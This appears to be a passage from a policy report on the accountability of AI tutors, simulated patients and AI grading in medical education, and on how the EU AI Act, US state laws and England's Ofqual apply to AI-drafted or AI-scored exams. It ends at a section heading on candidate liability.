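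There is also little research on whether AI tutors help trainees learn. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* (Zhong, Cao and Zhou, 2026) covers 42 studies on training in ear, nose and throat medicine. Thirty-three tested how well models performed, mostly on exam-style questions, and only three tested an educational intervention.

Inexperienced people seem easier to mislead, as Dratsch and colleagues found in an experiment with radiologists reading mammograms. Medical students know less than even an inexperienced radiologist, so telling them to check an AI tutor's answers is probably not enough. There seems to be no comparable trial in which students use a tutor with planted errors and are tested months later on what they remember.

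Other students are unlikely to notice a tutor's error, since they don't see the conversation. A teacher can find it only by reading the logs. If the school supplies the tutor, its faculty should answer for what the tutor teaches. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits American MD programmes. Its *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026) already makes a faculty committee responsible for the content and teaching methods of the whole programme, which would presumably include a tutor in a required course.

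If a student uses a personal ChatGPT account instead, the school is responsible at most for how well it taught the student to check the output. This gives schools an incentive not to supply a tutor, but their students will probably use chatbots anyway, and the schools will have no logs in which to find the errors.

### Simulated patients

A simulated patient gives the school something more definite to approve, because a teacher normally writes the case and the model improvises within it. The model can still add a symptom, contradict itself or agree with a leading question. The student may notice something odd but will probably blame it on having asked a clumsy question. Someone could find the error by comparing the transcript with the written case, and software could do an initial check.

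The number of conversations makes them difficult for people to check. *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores* describes a Chinese medical college where practice with six AI patients was required coursework and counted toward credit. The study analysed 3,004 practice sessions by 473 students. Reading all of them at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours.

Speech adds another source of error. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, 92 students talked to a simulated patient, and supervisors noticed that the software occasionally misheard medical terms and rapid speech. The students had learned to repeat or rephrase their questions when it did. This workaround is good enough for practice, but if the conversation counts toward a grade, the student may lose time or marks because of the software. The supervisors noted these errors only informally,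 so a student would have had little evidence for an appeal.

A school that refuses to use simulated patients also gives up their benefits. 2 Minute Medicine summarises a trial in which students who trained with an AI platform had a median score of 11.4 on clinical exam stations marked by faculty, compared with 10.7 for a control group. The students who used the platform also reported less stress.

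The teacher who wrote the case should answer for its medical content, and whoever chose and configured the system should answer for how far the system strays from the case. In many courses the course director will fill both roles and may have no practical way to test the software. The school should therefore help the director test it before making the exercise compulsory.

### Feedback

Students can sometimes catch a model's false criticism of their work, but undeserved praise is harder to catch. A student told to ask about allergies next time, for example, may remember having asked. In *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, a pilot study, an AI system reliably confirmed the actions that trainees had completed but often failed to detect the ones they had omitted. Such a system might tell a trainee who forgot a step that everything went well,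 and the trainee would have no reason to complain.

A preclinical neuroscience course used a language model to score students' answers to interactive cases. According to *Integrating AI-Enabled Interactive Case-Based Learning in a Preclinical Neurosciences Course*, the 172 students averaged 85% on the midterm, compared with 82% for the previous year's class. The final exam averages were 89% and 88%, a difference that chance could explain. The comparison was not randomised, so the classes may have differed in other ways.

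The course director periodically read samples of the AI's feedback and found nothing unsafe and no major inconsistencies, but no teacher rated the feedback against a structured guide. The director's checks are more reassuring the more comments they covered. If a sample of 60 comments contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) that 60 comments would all be free of errors. If each of the 172 students received 20 comments, a 5% error rate would mean 172 flawed comments, an average of one per student.

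Some teachers instead let a model draft the feedback and then sign it. A teacher who watched the student can check the draft against memory, but one who did not can check little more than the wording. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, also worry that teachers who routinely rely on drafts may pay less attention to the student. This is plausible but hard to measure. The teacher who signs should answer for the comment, and a school that wants the signature to be meaningful should request it only from people who saw the work.

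### Grading at UT Southwestern

Grading has the most immediate consequences, and UT Southwestern, a medical school in Dallas, has used a model for it since 2023. In an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), students see an actor playing a patient in each of several rooms and often write a note afterwards. *Rubrics to Prompts* (Jamieson, 2024) describes how the school used GPT-4 to score the notes of 245 students at ten stations. The school estimated that this cut human grading effort by 91%, and students got their results in days instead of weeks.

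Before the launch, staff tested the system on notes from earlier years. It agreed with human graders on up to 89.7% of scored items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply that pₑ was about 0.51, since (0.897 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.79. The notes in the school's wider analysis had about 15 scored items each, so the model and a human grader would still differ on one or two items per note.

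The system, now called MAPLES, also analyses audio and video. Jamieson Lab's *About the Project* reports that MAPLES has graded more than 7,000 encounters involving over 3,200 students, including for assessments that count. The lab gives a kappa of 0.83 between MAPLES and expert raters, compared with 0.73 between human raters. Kappa depends on how often graders award each item, so this comparison is fair only if both figures come from similar items, and the lab does not say whether they do.

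The lab describes several checks. A person must review roughly the 20% of scores the system is least confident in. According to Jamieson Lab's *SAIL 2026*, reviewers give priority to students with low scores, and large disagreements between the AI and a reviewer go to faculty. Reviewers can accept a score or change it and record their reasons. The exported record contains the AI's score, the final score, the evidence cited and the reviewer's comments. A student who appeals would therefore have far more information about how they were scored than most exam candidates do.

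Like NCCA's rules on scoring, these checks protect students from undeserved low marks better than they protect patients from undeserved high ones. If the system confidently gives a student a high score, a human may never review it. The omissions in the cardiac arrest study, which involved a different system, show why this could matter. UT Southwestern could guard against this by having faculty regrade a random sample of these high scores.

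The lab that built the system also reports how accurate it is, much as ACS did for its own bar exam questions. An outside evaluation would be more convincing. UT Southwestern's *AI Innovations in Medical Education* (2026) describes the university's wider plan to score clinical competencies from notes, audio and video, and states that the university "now will embark upon the hard work of validating these methods". A $300,000 grant is paying for work to extend the system to other University of Texas medical schools, which would give people outside the lab a good opportunity to test it.

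### Are human graders better?

Human graders make mistakes too, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on them. Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model*, compared GPT-3.5 with the actors who normally scored students' notes, covering 168 students and 85 items per note. The model scored 1.0% of items incorrectly, or about one per student, while the actors scored 7.2% incorrectly, or about six per student. *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education* cautions that the result may not hold for other schools, cases and languages.

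Similar average scores can hide disagreement about individual students. In the study of 92 students and a voice-based patient, the median score was 93 from the AI and 94 from human raters. Each gave 17 students more than 95, but only six students were in both groups. If the two sets of scores had been unrelated, about three students would have been in both. A school that awarded honours above 95 would have honoured mostly different students depending on whether the AI or a human marked them. This doesn't show that the AI was wrong, because only one person rated each student and some raters were much more generous than others.

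*Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which an examiner and a model each score a student's history-taking. The school accepts the scores for items on which they agree, and an expert decides the rest. When experts audited the accepted scores, they confirmed 99.1% of them. After expert correction, 29.2% of the examiners' grade bands changed, compared with 19.2% of the model's. The experts' workload fell by about 90%.

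The comparison may favour the model because the reference scores, like the model's, depended on transcripts. An examiner in the room can notice a tone of voice or a gesture that a transcript omits. Still, using the model to check a single examiner looks better than handing it most of the grading. This costs more, since an examiner still has to score every student, but no student's grade depends on the model alone.

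### Educational entrustment

Medical educators use the word entrustment for the decision to let a trainee do a task with less supervision. A resident might be ready to take a patient's history alone but not to insert a central line. Patil and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. In their six-level scheme, a school decides for each function what the tool may do, on what evidence and under whose supervision, rather than approving or banning the tool as a whole.

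| Level | What the AI may do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No entrustment | No autonomous or unreviewed decisions on admissions, grading, professionalism or progression | Excluded for now |
| 1. Clerical assistant | Format, summarise, translate and draft low-stakes material | Human review |
| 2. Learning aid | Explain, quiz and give practice feedback | Students learn to verify answers and record significant help |
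| 3. Simulator or coach | Play patients and prompt clinical reasoning | Teachers define the scenario, review outputs and monitor the effect on learning |
| 4. Co-designer | Help write cases, marking guides and exam questions | Expert validation, version control and a check for bias |
| 5. Decision support | Inform judgements about students, such as who needs help | Local validation, an audit trail, an accountable person and a right of appeal |

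A school would first classify each use of AI by its stakes, the AI's autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. It would then choose an approved tool, test it locally, monitor it, and revise or withdraw it when the evidence changes. Each activity would have a named owner and a record of the model, date, settings and prompts.

Patil and colleagues point out a limit to the comparison with trainees. Unlike a resident, a model doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, isn't morally accountable for the result, and may get worse after an update. Supervisors can therefore build up trust in a resident over the years, but they have to renew their trust in a model whenever it changes. Keeping the model fixed is one way to reduce this work. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* describes a system for scoring students' medical records that used one version of DeepSeek-V3 throughout.

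The levels are supposed to reflect how much damage an unreviewed error could do, but tutors seem to be ranked too low. Patil and colleagues put learning aids at level 2, below simulated patients, although a tutor's wrong dose is more likely to reach a real patient than a simulated patient's mistake. They acknowledge that the stakes rise in the clinical years, but argue that students in earlier years can easily check errors against a "still-developing knowledge base". This is hard to accept, since students need a tutor because of gaps in that knowledge. It would be safer to treat questions about doses and emergencies as a separate function with stricter conditions.

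UT Southwestern's grading is also difficult to place. Faculty have final authority over grades, which suggests level 5. But if no person looks at most of the individual scores, those scores come close to the unreviewed grading that level 0 excludes. The level depends largely on whether approving a total counts as reviewing it. Given the evidence about reviewers in earlier sections, approval should count only if the reviewer has seen enough of the underlying scores to disagree with the total.

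The framework is a proposal and gives no thresholds for evidence, so a school would have to set its own. To test a tutor, a pharmacist could write 300 questions about doses, including doses for children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease, and the school could refuse to release the tutor if it made a serious error on any of them. A perfect result would suggest an error rate below about 1% on similar questions, and the school could repeat the test after each update.

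Evaluating a model for clinical training requires evidence beyond its accuracy. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* that the critical test is whether trainees still perform well without the AI guidance. They consider it a plausible risk that AI erodes surgeons' manual skills, but say nobody has yet established that it does.

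### What medical education bodies require

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) offers the broadest advice. Its *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, last revised in July 2025, sets out seven principles, including human judgement, transparency, privacy and regular evaluation. The AAMC discloses that ChatGPT generated the first draft. Its *Ensure Ethical and Transparent Use* adds practical suggestions, such as documenting when, where and how a school uses AI and giving people a way to report concerns. But the AAMC designed the principles to be flexible, and it does not penalise schools that ignore them.

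The LCME can withdraw accreditation, but its standards for 2027–28 mention AI only as a subject students must learn about. Several of its general rules would still apply to a model used in assessment. Faculty must set the standards of achievement. Assessment must be fair and timely, and final grades must be available within six weeks. Before a school takes action that may affect a student's status, it must disclose its evidence and let the student respond. The student can appeal an adverse decision about advancement, graduation or dismissal. A school that dismissed a student because of a model's scores would therefore have to show what those scores were based on.

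An LCME standard requires schools to ensure that "all persons who teach, supervise, and/or assess medical students" are adequately prepared. This covers a resident who teaches students but leaves an obvious gap for tutoring software, because the standard applies only to people. The simplest amendment would require schools to show that software is fit to teach or assess before students depend on it. LCME has listed the effect of AI on education and assessment among the challenges it must address, and it took public comments on its draft standards for 2028–29 until September 2026.

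The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits residencies, is making a major revision to its common requirements. Those requirements have long made the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, ultimately responsible for a patient's care, and every other doctor involved shares that responsibility. This covers a wrong prescription whatever its source, but it doesn't settle who should be responsible for a language model tutor that taught a resident the wrong dose.

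The most specific American rules are for courses that qualified clinicians take to stay up to date. ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the accreditor of continuing medical education, separates fixed material from answers that a model produces in real time. Named, qualified people must approve slides, handouts and assessments before learners see them, and the provider must record who reviewed what and when. For real-time answers, identified, experienced clinicians must rigorously oversee the system and the processes behind it.

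ACCME makes the course provider "fully responsible" for educational content, and learners are reminded that final responsibility for clinical decisions rests with the human professional. These duties are compatible because the provider is responsible for what it taught and the doctor for how he or she used it. The reminder therefore does not release the provider. This is the right distinction for tutors, and LCME could borrow it. ACCME also encourages providers to use AI to write wrong answer options, which the exam research suggests models do badly.

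In Britain, the General Medical Council both licenses doctors and sets standards for medical schools and postgraduate training. Its education standards, *Promoting excellence*, took effect in 2016 and predate these models, but they require training organisations to give learners appropriate clinical supervision at all times. Because it has both powers, the Council could in principle trace an error on the ward back to the doctor's training, which no single American accreditor can do.

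Canadian guidance is more direct about AI, although this example comes from a university, not a regulator. Queen's University tells residency supervisors to ensure that AI-supported work does not bypass critical safety checks. MedBiquitous, a standards programme of the AAMC, has called for national standards and accountability frameworks to be developed with accreditors.

### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical case, a final-year student asks the school's language-model tutor for the treatment dose of enoxaparin, an anticlotting drug, in a patient with severe kidney disease. The tutor answers "1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours". That is the usual dose, but the American label halves the daily amount for such patients, to 1 mg per kilogram once a day.

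Eight months later the student is a resident at another hospital and treats an 80-kilogram patient with a blood clot and severe kidney disease. The resident prescribes 80 mg twice a day instead of once. The supervisor approves the order because the dose looks familiar, and the patient has a serious bleed.

| Party | What it should have done | What it should explain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Checked the dose against the patient's kidney function | Why there was no check, and where the dose came from |
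| Supervisor | Reviewed the order with the kidney result in view | Why the order passed |
| Hospital | Provided a drug reference, a pharmacist's check or a software alert, and enough supervision | Why every safeguard failed |
| School | Tested the tutor on doses, kept logs and named an owner | How the error got through, and which other students received it |
| Vendor | Tested the product, recorded the model's version and warned of changes | Whether the fault lay in the model, the source text or the set-up |

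The resident should have looked up the dose, as doctors are expected to do for a high-risk drug. But a warning that AI can make mistakes would hardly have helped by then. Such warnings work when the answer is on the screen, and eight months later the resident remembered the dose as an ordinary fact. Patri (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in residency education and family medicine*, recalls a resident who brought a clinical answer from ChatGPT and asked whether it was right. A supervisor can easily correct an answer when a resident asks about it, but in the enoxaparin case the supervisor did not know there was anything to ask about.

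The supervisor and the hospital are the most accountable for the harm to the patient, because they had the kidney result and the last chance to act on it. If the supervisor was responsible for 40 patients that night, more of the blame shifts to whoever arranged the staffing. The supervisor is more to blame if they dismissed a clear alert from the hospital's software.

Velmovitsky, Arbuckle and Papadopoulou (2026) write in *Ethical considerations of large language models* that responsibility for harm from decisions made with the help of these models "remains unresolved". In clinical training, the doctors' professional duties are fairly clear, but how much responsibility belongs to the school and the vendor is much less clear. Whether the patient could sue either of them is a separate legal question.

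The school owes a correction to the other students who may have learned the same dose, even if none of their patients was harmed. It might argue that textbooks contain errors too and that doctors are supposed to check doses, which is a fair reply to the claim that it caused the bleed but doesn't remove this duty. If the school kept the conversations, the named owner could search them for enoxaparin, identify everyone who received the wrong answer and write to them, including those who have graduated. Otherwise, the school could only send a general warning.

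The vendor's responsibility depends on what caused the error. If the tutor relied on an outdated guideline that the school had uploaded, the school made the mistake. If the guideline was correct but the tutor did not follow it, the vendor should explain why its tests did not detect the error. If the error began after the developer updated the model, the vendor should also say whether it knew about the update and retested the tutor.

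The hardest step may be informing the school of the error. School policies often don't cover the setting where the harm occurs. For example, George Washington University's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the MD Program* cover medical students but not residents or clinical operations, which fall under other policies. The hospital will probably investigate the prescription, retrain the resident and perhaps add a software alert, without learning that a tutor was involved. It could close much of this gap by asking in every review of a medication error where the doctor learned the dose, and by telling the school if the doctor learned it from a tutor.

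## Duties under AI laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI law, names education as a high-risk area, but its heaviest duties apply to systems that select, grade or monitor people. These duties mostly do not cover tutors, so the Act may not require a school to test an AI tutor before students rely on what it teaches about doses. The duties also may not cover the drafting of exam questions, and they do not apply until December 2027.

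### Which uses the EU treats as high-risk

The Act classifies an AI system by its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) goes through the four high-risk uses in education and vocational training, which are systems meant to:

- "determine access or admission" to an institution or course, or assign people to one
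- "evaluate learning outcomes"
- "assess the appropriate level of education" for a person
- "monitor and detect prohibited behaviour" during tests

The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems but places extra duties on those who supply and use them. It bans software that infers people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban would probably apply to a medical school that used software to grade students' empathy from their faces or tone of voice. It probably would not cover grading the words in a transcript, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data.

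The European Commission would treat an AI system as evaluating learning outcomes only if it feeds into summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, rather than only formative assessment, which helps the student improve. In clinical training, a model that scores students' notes in a graded clinical exam is therefore high-risk. So is a learning assistant that gives ongoing feedback, if teachers also use its reports to set grades. A tutor or simulated patient used only for practice is not high-risk.

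This makes sense if the danger is an unfair grade, but the result is odd in medicine. The Act would attach fewer duties to the tutor that taught the wrong dose of enoxaparin than to software that marks a vocabulary quiz counting toward a final grade. For such a tutor, the Act mainly requires that students know they are dealing with a machine.

### Does writing exam questions count?

Ripoll Y Schmitz and Sonnleitner (2026) work on Luxembourg's national school tests and have tried using GPT-4 to write reading passages for them. In *From Promise to Practice*, a white paper from the University of Luxembourg, they argue that a general-purpose model becomes part of a high-risk system once a testing organisation uses it to produce such passages, because the passages form the basis for evaluating what pupils have learned. They take this view even though their own test has low stakes for the pupils.

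The Commission's draft, published two months later, points the other way. It relies on an exception for systems that fall under a listed use but do not materially influence decisions about people. A system can qualify if it does any one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
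4. It performs a preparatory task before the assessment.

The exception never applies to profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as ability or performance. The table lists the draft's examples closest to exam work.

| What the tool does | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a teacher's finished exam for ambiguous wording | Exempt | It improves completed work without changing the content or difficulty |
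| Suggests questions a teacher could use to assess a student's readiness for a course | Exempt | It prepares for an assessment that the teacher makes |
| Calculates a weighted average of existing grades | Exempt | It performs a narrow calculation |
| Flags an instructor whose grading suddenly changes | Exempt | A person investigates and decides |
| Proposes grades for exams that count | High-risk | It evaluates the student |
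| Watches candidates for cheating in a certification exam | High-risk | It monitors behaviour during a test |

None of these is a chatbot that drafts licensing exam questions. The readiness tool is the closest, and the reason for exempting it applies fairly well to such a chatbot. Nobody is evaluated until they answer a question, every candidate may get the same one, and experts can reject it beforehand.

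However, the European Commission wants the exceptions read narrowly, and a preparatory task must have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The exam checker is exempt partly because it does not change the exam's content or difficulty. A model that drafts whole questions affects both. In the Swiss specialty exam, the model's questions were easier than those written by humans.

The draft's approach seems the better reading of the law, because the Act lists systems that evaluate people, and writing a question doesn't evaluate anyone. The white paper gives a better account of the risk, since a regulator could reasonably worry more about a hundred flawed questions, each affecting thousands of candidates, than about one badly scored essay. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the draft guidelines are non-binding, the consultation on them closed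 in July, and the Commission was expected to finish them by the end of the year.

A certifying body could lose the exemption by connecting its AI tools. The draft treats several AI components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If one model writes an essay question and its marking guide, and a second model uses the guide to score the answers, the guide shapes every score. The first model then probably becomes part of a high-risk system. Keeping drafting and scoring truly separate would avoid this.

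Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the high-risk category. The European Commission reasons that oversight is one of the duties of a high-risk system, so it can't also exempt the system from the category. This is sensible, given how often reviewers miss errors. A supplier that relies on an exception must document its reasons before it puts the system into use, and must enter the system in an EU database. A tool that falls outside the listed uses needs no such record, and this probably applies to an ordinary chatbot that a question writer uses.

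### Is a licensing body an educational institution?

Even essay scoring might fall outside the education category if the organisation doing it is not in education. In its draft, the European Commission would apply the category only to systems used within educational and vocational training institutions, or in their context. It interprets that phrase broadly, to include private institutions, adult education and continuing education. But a licensing body that sets exams but does not teach does not obviously fit, and the draft's education chapter does not mention licensing bodies.

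There are good arguments for including licensing exams in the high-risk category. The draft describes evaluating learning outcomes as measuring, against a standard, the knowledge and skills people acquire in education or training, which is what a bar or nursing exam does. It also explains the category by the effect on people's educational and professional paths. Even a self-study tool would be high-risk under the draft if it led to a credential that public authorities recognise, so it would be strange to leave out an exam that leads to a licence.

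A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives some support to the opposite view. It uses tools for assessing applications for "public permits or licences" as an example of AI that is outside the high-risk category but can still restrict people's rights. This is weak evidence, because the recital concerns bias in eligibility checks and probably wasn't written with professional exams in mind.

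Another route to high-risk status might be the Act's category for employment and "access to self-employment", since many lawyers and doctors work for themselves. But the uses listed in that category are recruiting or selecting people and managing them at work, and a licence allows someone to look for clients without selecting them for any job. The Commission could settle this with one sentence in the final guidelines. Until it does, a cautious licensing body should assume that AI scoring is high-risk.

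### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides most duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The table shows how these duties apply to a system that scores essays.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable harms, such as unfair fails, and reduce them throughout the system's life | Watch how the system performs, and stop using it and report if it presents a serious risk |
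| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, for example essays from all the languages of the exam | Supply suitable input, such as legible scans, where it controls the input |
| Records | Keep technical documents and build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand and override it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
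| Instructions | State the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Follow the instructions |
| People affected | Give the deployer what it needs to interpret the output | Tell candidates that a high-risk system helps decide their result |

The deployer's oversight duty matches several of the conditions for meaningful review, including the authority to reject a score. Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most high-risk systems. After a significant adverse decision, a candidate can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

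For AI systems used in education, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside inspector has to approve the system first. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Each country decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies. Fines do not compensate people harmed by a system, who would have to claim damages under other law, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

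The July amendments removed one obstacle to checking exams for bias. A certifying body needs to know which candidates are disabled or belong to ethnic minorities to find out whether a scoring model treats them unfairly, but European data protection law restricts the use of such information. The European Parliament and Council now allow both providers and deployers to use it to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be adequate and they meet strict security conditions. Deployers are not required to do so, and a certifying body can therefore still choose not to check.

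### A licensing body with a public chatbot

A hypothetical public body licenses physiotherapists in an EU country. Its contractor drafts 40 multiple-choice questions with an ordinary chatbot account. The body's own staff paste 2,000 candidates' essays into the same chatbot, ask it to score each one out of 20, and change a score only when it looks odd.

The contractor is the deployer of the chatbot used to draft the questions. If the Commission keeps to its draft, this use is probably not high-risk, and neither the contractor nor the licensing body has to test the questions, log the prompts or tell candidates. The Act requires only that they take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the July amendments, organisations no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

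The essay scoring is much more serious because it evaluates individuals, counts toward a licence and appears to be profiling, so none of the exceptions would apply. The chatbot's developer did not sell it for scoring exams. Under Article 25 of the Act, whoever changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The licensing body would therefore be both provider and deployer. It would have to produce technical documents, a risk management system and instructions for the scoring system, which its staff may see as just a website they use.

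When a licensing body adopts the method for every candidate, someone other than the developer has chosen a purpose for the system. The body might object that it has modified nothing and has only typed into a chatbot. That argument has some appeal for one employee's experiment but is hard to accept for use across an organisation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, warns that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern, so the licensing body has good reason to write down what it may use a chatbot for.

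The new provider also needs information that only the original provider has. The European Parliament and Council require the original provider to cooperate by sharing technical documents, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty by including this prohibition in its terms, and most have an obvious reason to do so.

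A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs. The amendments made breaches of either rule punishable by fines. It is unclear whether a developer that had prohibited high-risk use would have to sign such an agreement. In practice, the developer would probably reply, with some justification, that the licensing body should not be using the product this way.

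The licensing body has several safer choices:

- It could buy a system designed for scoring exams, whose vendor would be the provider. It should be careful about branding, because an organisation that puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system also becomes a provider.
- It could let human examiners score the essays and use AI only to find examiners whose marking has changed. The draft treats a similar tool as exempt.
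- It could use the chatbot only to give feedback on practice essays that don't count.

A model that acts as a second examiner would not be exempt, because it proposes its own score for each candidate and the exception for detecting patterns covers only comparison with past decisions. Using a model alongside a human looked promising in the study by Feng and colleagues, but the law puts this relatively careful use in the same category as letting a model score alone. That seems acceptable as long as the duties are proportionate, but it may lead some boards to keep a single human examiner with no check.

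### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The white paper from Luxembourg, written in March, still gives that date for most of them, alongside a proposed extension to February 2027. The July amendments replaced both. The current dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans, including the one on inferring emotions in education, and the duty on AI literacy |
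| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are interacting with AI |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in education and the other listed areas |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering quality management at organisations that provide AI systems. A provider that follows such a standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without the remaining standards, a licensing body has to work out for itself how accurate an essay scorer must be.

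Systems already in use before December 2027 become subject to the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private certifying body could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it indefinitely without meeting the duties. This gives an advantage to those who buy early and never improve the system. The advantage may be short for anyone who relies on a public chatbot, since developers often replace the underlying models, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

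In the meantime, data protection law already gives European candidates some protection. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed a professional exam, that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Candidates can generally ask to see this data, but the court held that the exam questions are not personal data.

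The same law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect people. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. That reasoning could apply when staff accept nearly all of a chatbot's essay scores. The physiotherapists' licensing body would then already need a legal basis for its method, whatever happens in 2027.

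### State laws in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and state laws on automated decisions are poorly suited to licensing. In 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about educational credentials such as degrees, diplomas or certificates. Businesses must comply from January 2027. People get notice beforehand, a right to ask how the technology reached its result and, with exceptions, a right to opt out.

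A commercial training company that let a model decide who earns its certificate would probably be covered. Most organisations in this field would not be, because the underlying privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size. That excludes the State Bar, other public licensing bodies and most non-profit certification boards. The rules also apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply when an examiner understands the model's score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Nor would they cover using a model to draft questions, because that involves no decision about a particular person.

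Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As enacted, it required those who build and use AI for consequential decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also gave people who received an adverse decision the right to an explanation and a chance to appeal. The law listed education and employment, among other areas, but did not name professional licences. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, so a certifying body should check the text now in force before relying on any of these duties.

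Colorado's approach would also not cover many exam errors. A wrong answer key that takes a mark from candidates in every group is unfair but not discriminatory. An older California rule has the same limit but suits licensing exams better. Section 12944 of the state's Government Code prohibits many state licensing boards from using an exam that disadvantages people because of race, sex or certain other characteristics, unless the board can show that the exam is job-related. The rule applies whether a person or a model wrote the questions. Its definition of a licensing board does not include the State Bar.

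State laws on AI in medicine mostly concern patients. Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. What a simulated patient or an AI tutor tells a student is not such a message. The state's September 2026 law on AI tools in patient care may apply only when someone is treating a real patient, though a medical school would need to check this. If so, the law could cover a resident who uses a tool on a ward but not a student who practises with the same tool in a classroom.

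The state's most direct rule on AI in exam content is therefore still AB 1651, the notice requirement for the bar exam.

### England's rule on marking

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, oversees the organisations that award school and vocational qualifications. In 2024 it said that AI cannot be the only marker of a student's work, because its rules require human judgement in marking. This is much easier to apply than the EU's categories, because an exam board doesn't have to work out whether it is a provider or whether its software performs a preparatory task.

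The rule doesn't specify how much the human must do. The physiotherapists' licensing body, which changes only scores that look odd, would be a good test of whether limited review is enough. An exam board that wants to meet the purpose of the rule as well as its wording could have its examiners mark the work before they see the model's score.

Ofqual also has an advantage in regulating AI-drafted questions, because it does not first have to decide whether drafting is a high-risk use of AI. Its general conditions require qualifications to be valid and reliable and to minimise bias, no matter how the exam board produced the questions. If a chatbot wrote a question with two defensible answers, Ofqual could ask the board why it used that question. It can fine an awarding organisation up to 10% of its turnover.

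Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, and the General Medical Council licenses doctors. Ofqual's rule on marking therefore doesn't bind medical schools when they grade students, or the Council when it decides who may practise.

### Who the laws leave out

If California had been in the EU during its February 2025 bar exam, with all of the AI Act's high-risk duties in force, the 29 questions drafted with ChatGPT would probably have been exempt or outside the law. The State Bar's short timetable and its failure to tell the court would not have breached the Act. The Act might have been more useful if the State Bar had used a model to score the essays.

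A law could cover the writing of exam questions without treating every draft as high-risk. It could require a licensing body to test each question on candidates before counting it toward their scores, or to publish how the questions performed afterwards. These duties would also cover questions written by people, which is an advantage because most of the flagged questions in California did not come from a language model. They would fit better in a law on licensing exams than in a law on AI.

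AI laws almost entirely leave out patients. The EU's right to an explanation belongs to the person the decision was about. A candidate whom a scoring model wrongly failed can use it, but a patient treated by a physiotherapist whom the model wrongly passed cannot, because the decision was about the physiotherapist.

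## Liability and remedies for candidates, trainees and patients

AI laws mostly regulate or punish organisations, so someone who wants compensation for flawed content usually has to sue under older rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. In most such claims, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty, broke it, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. These rules vary in detail between countries and American states, and courts have hardly begun to apply them to content from language models.

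### What a candidate must prove

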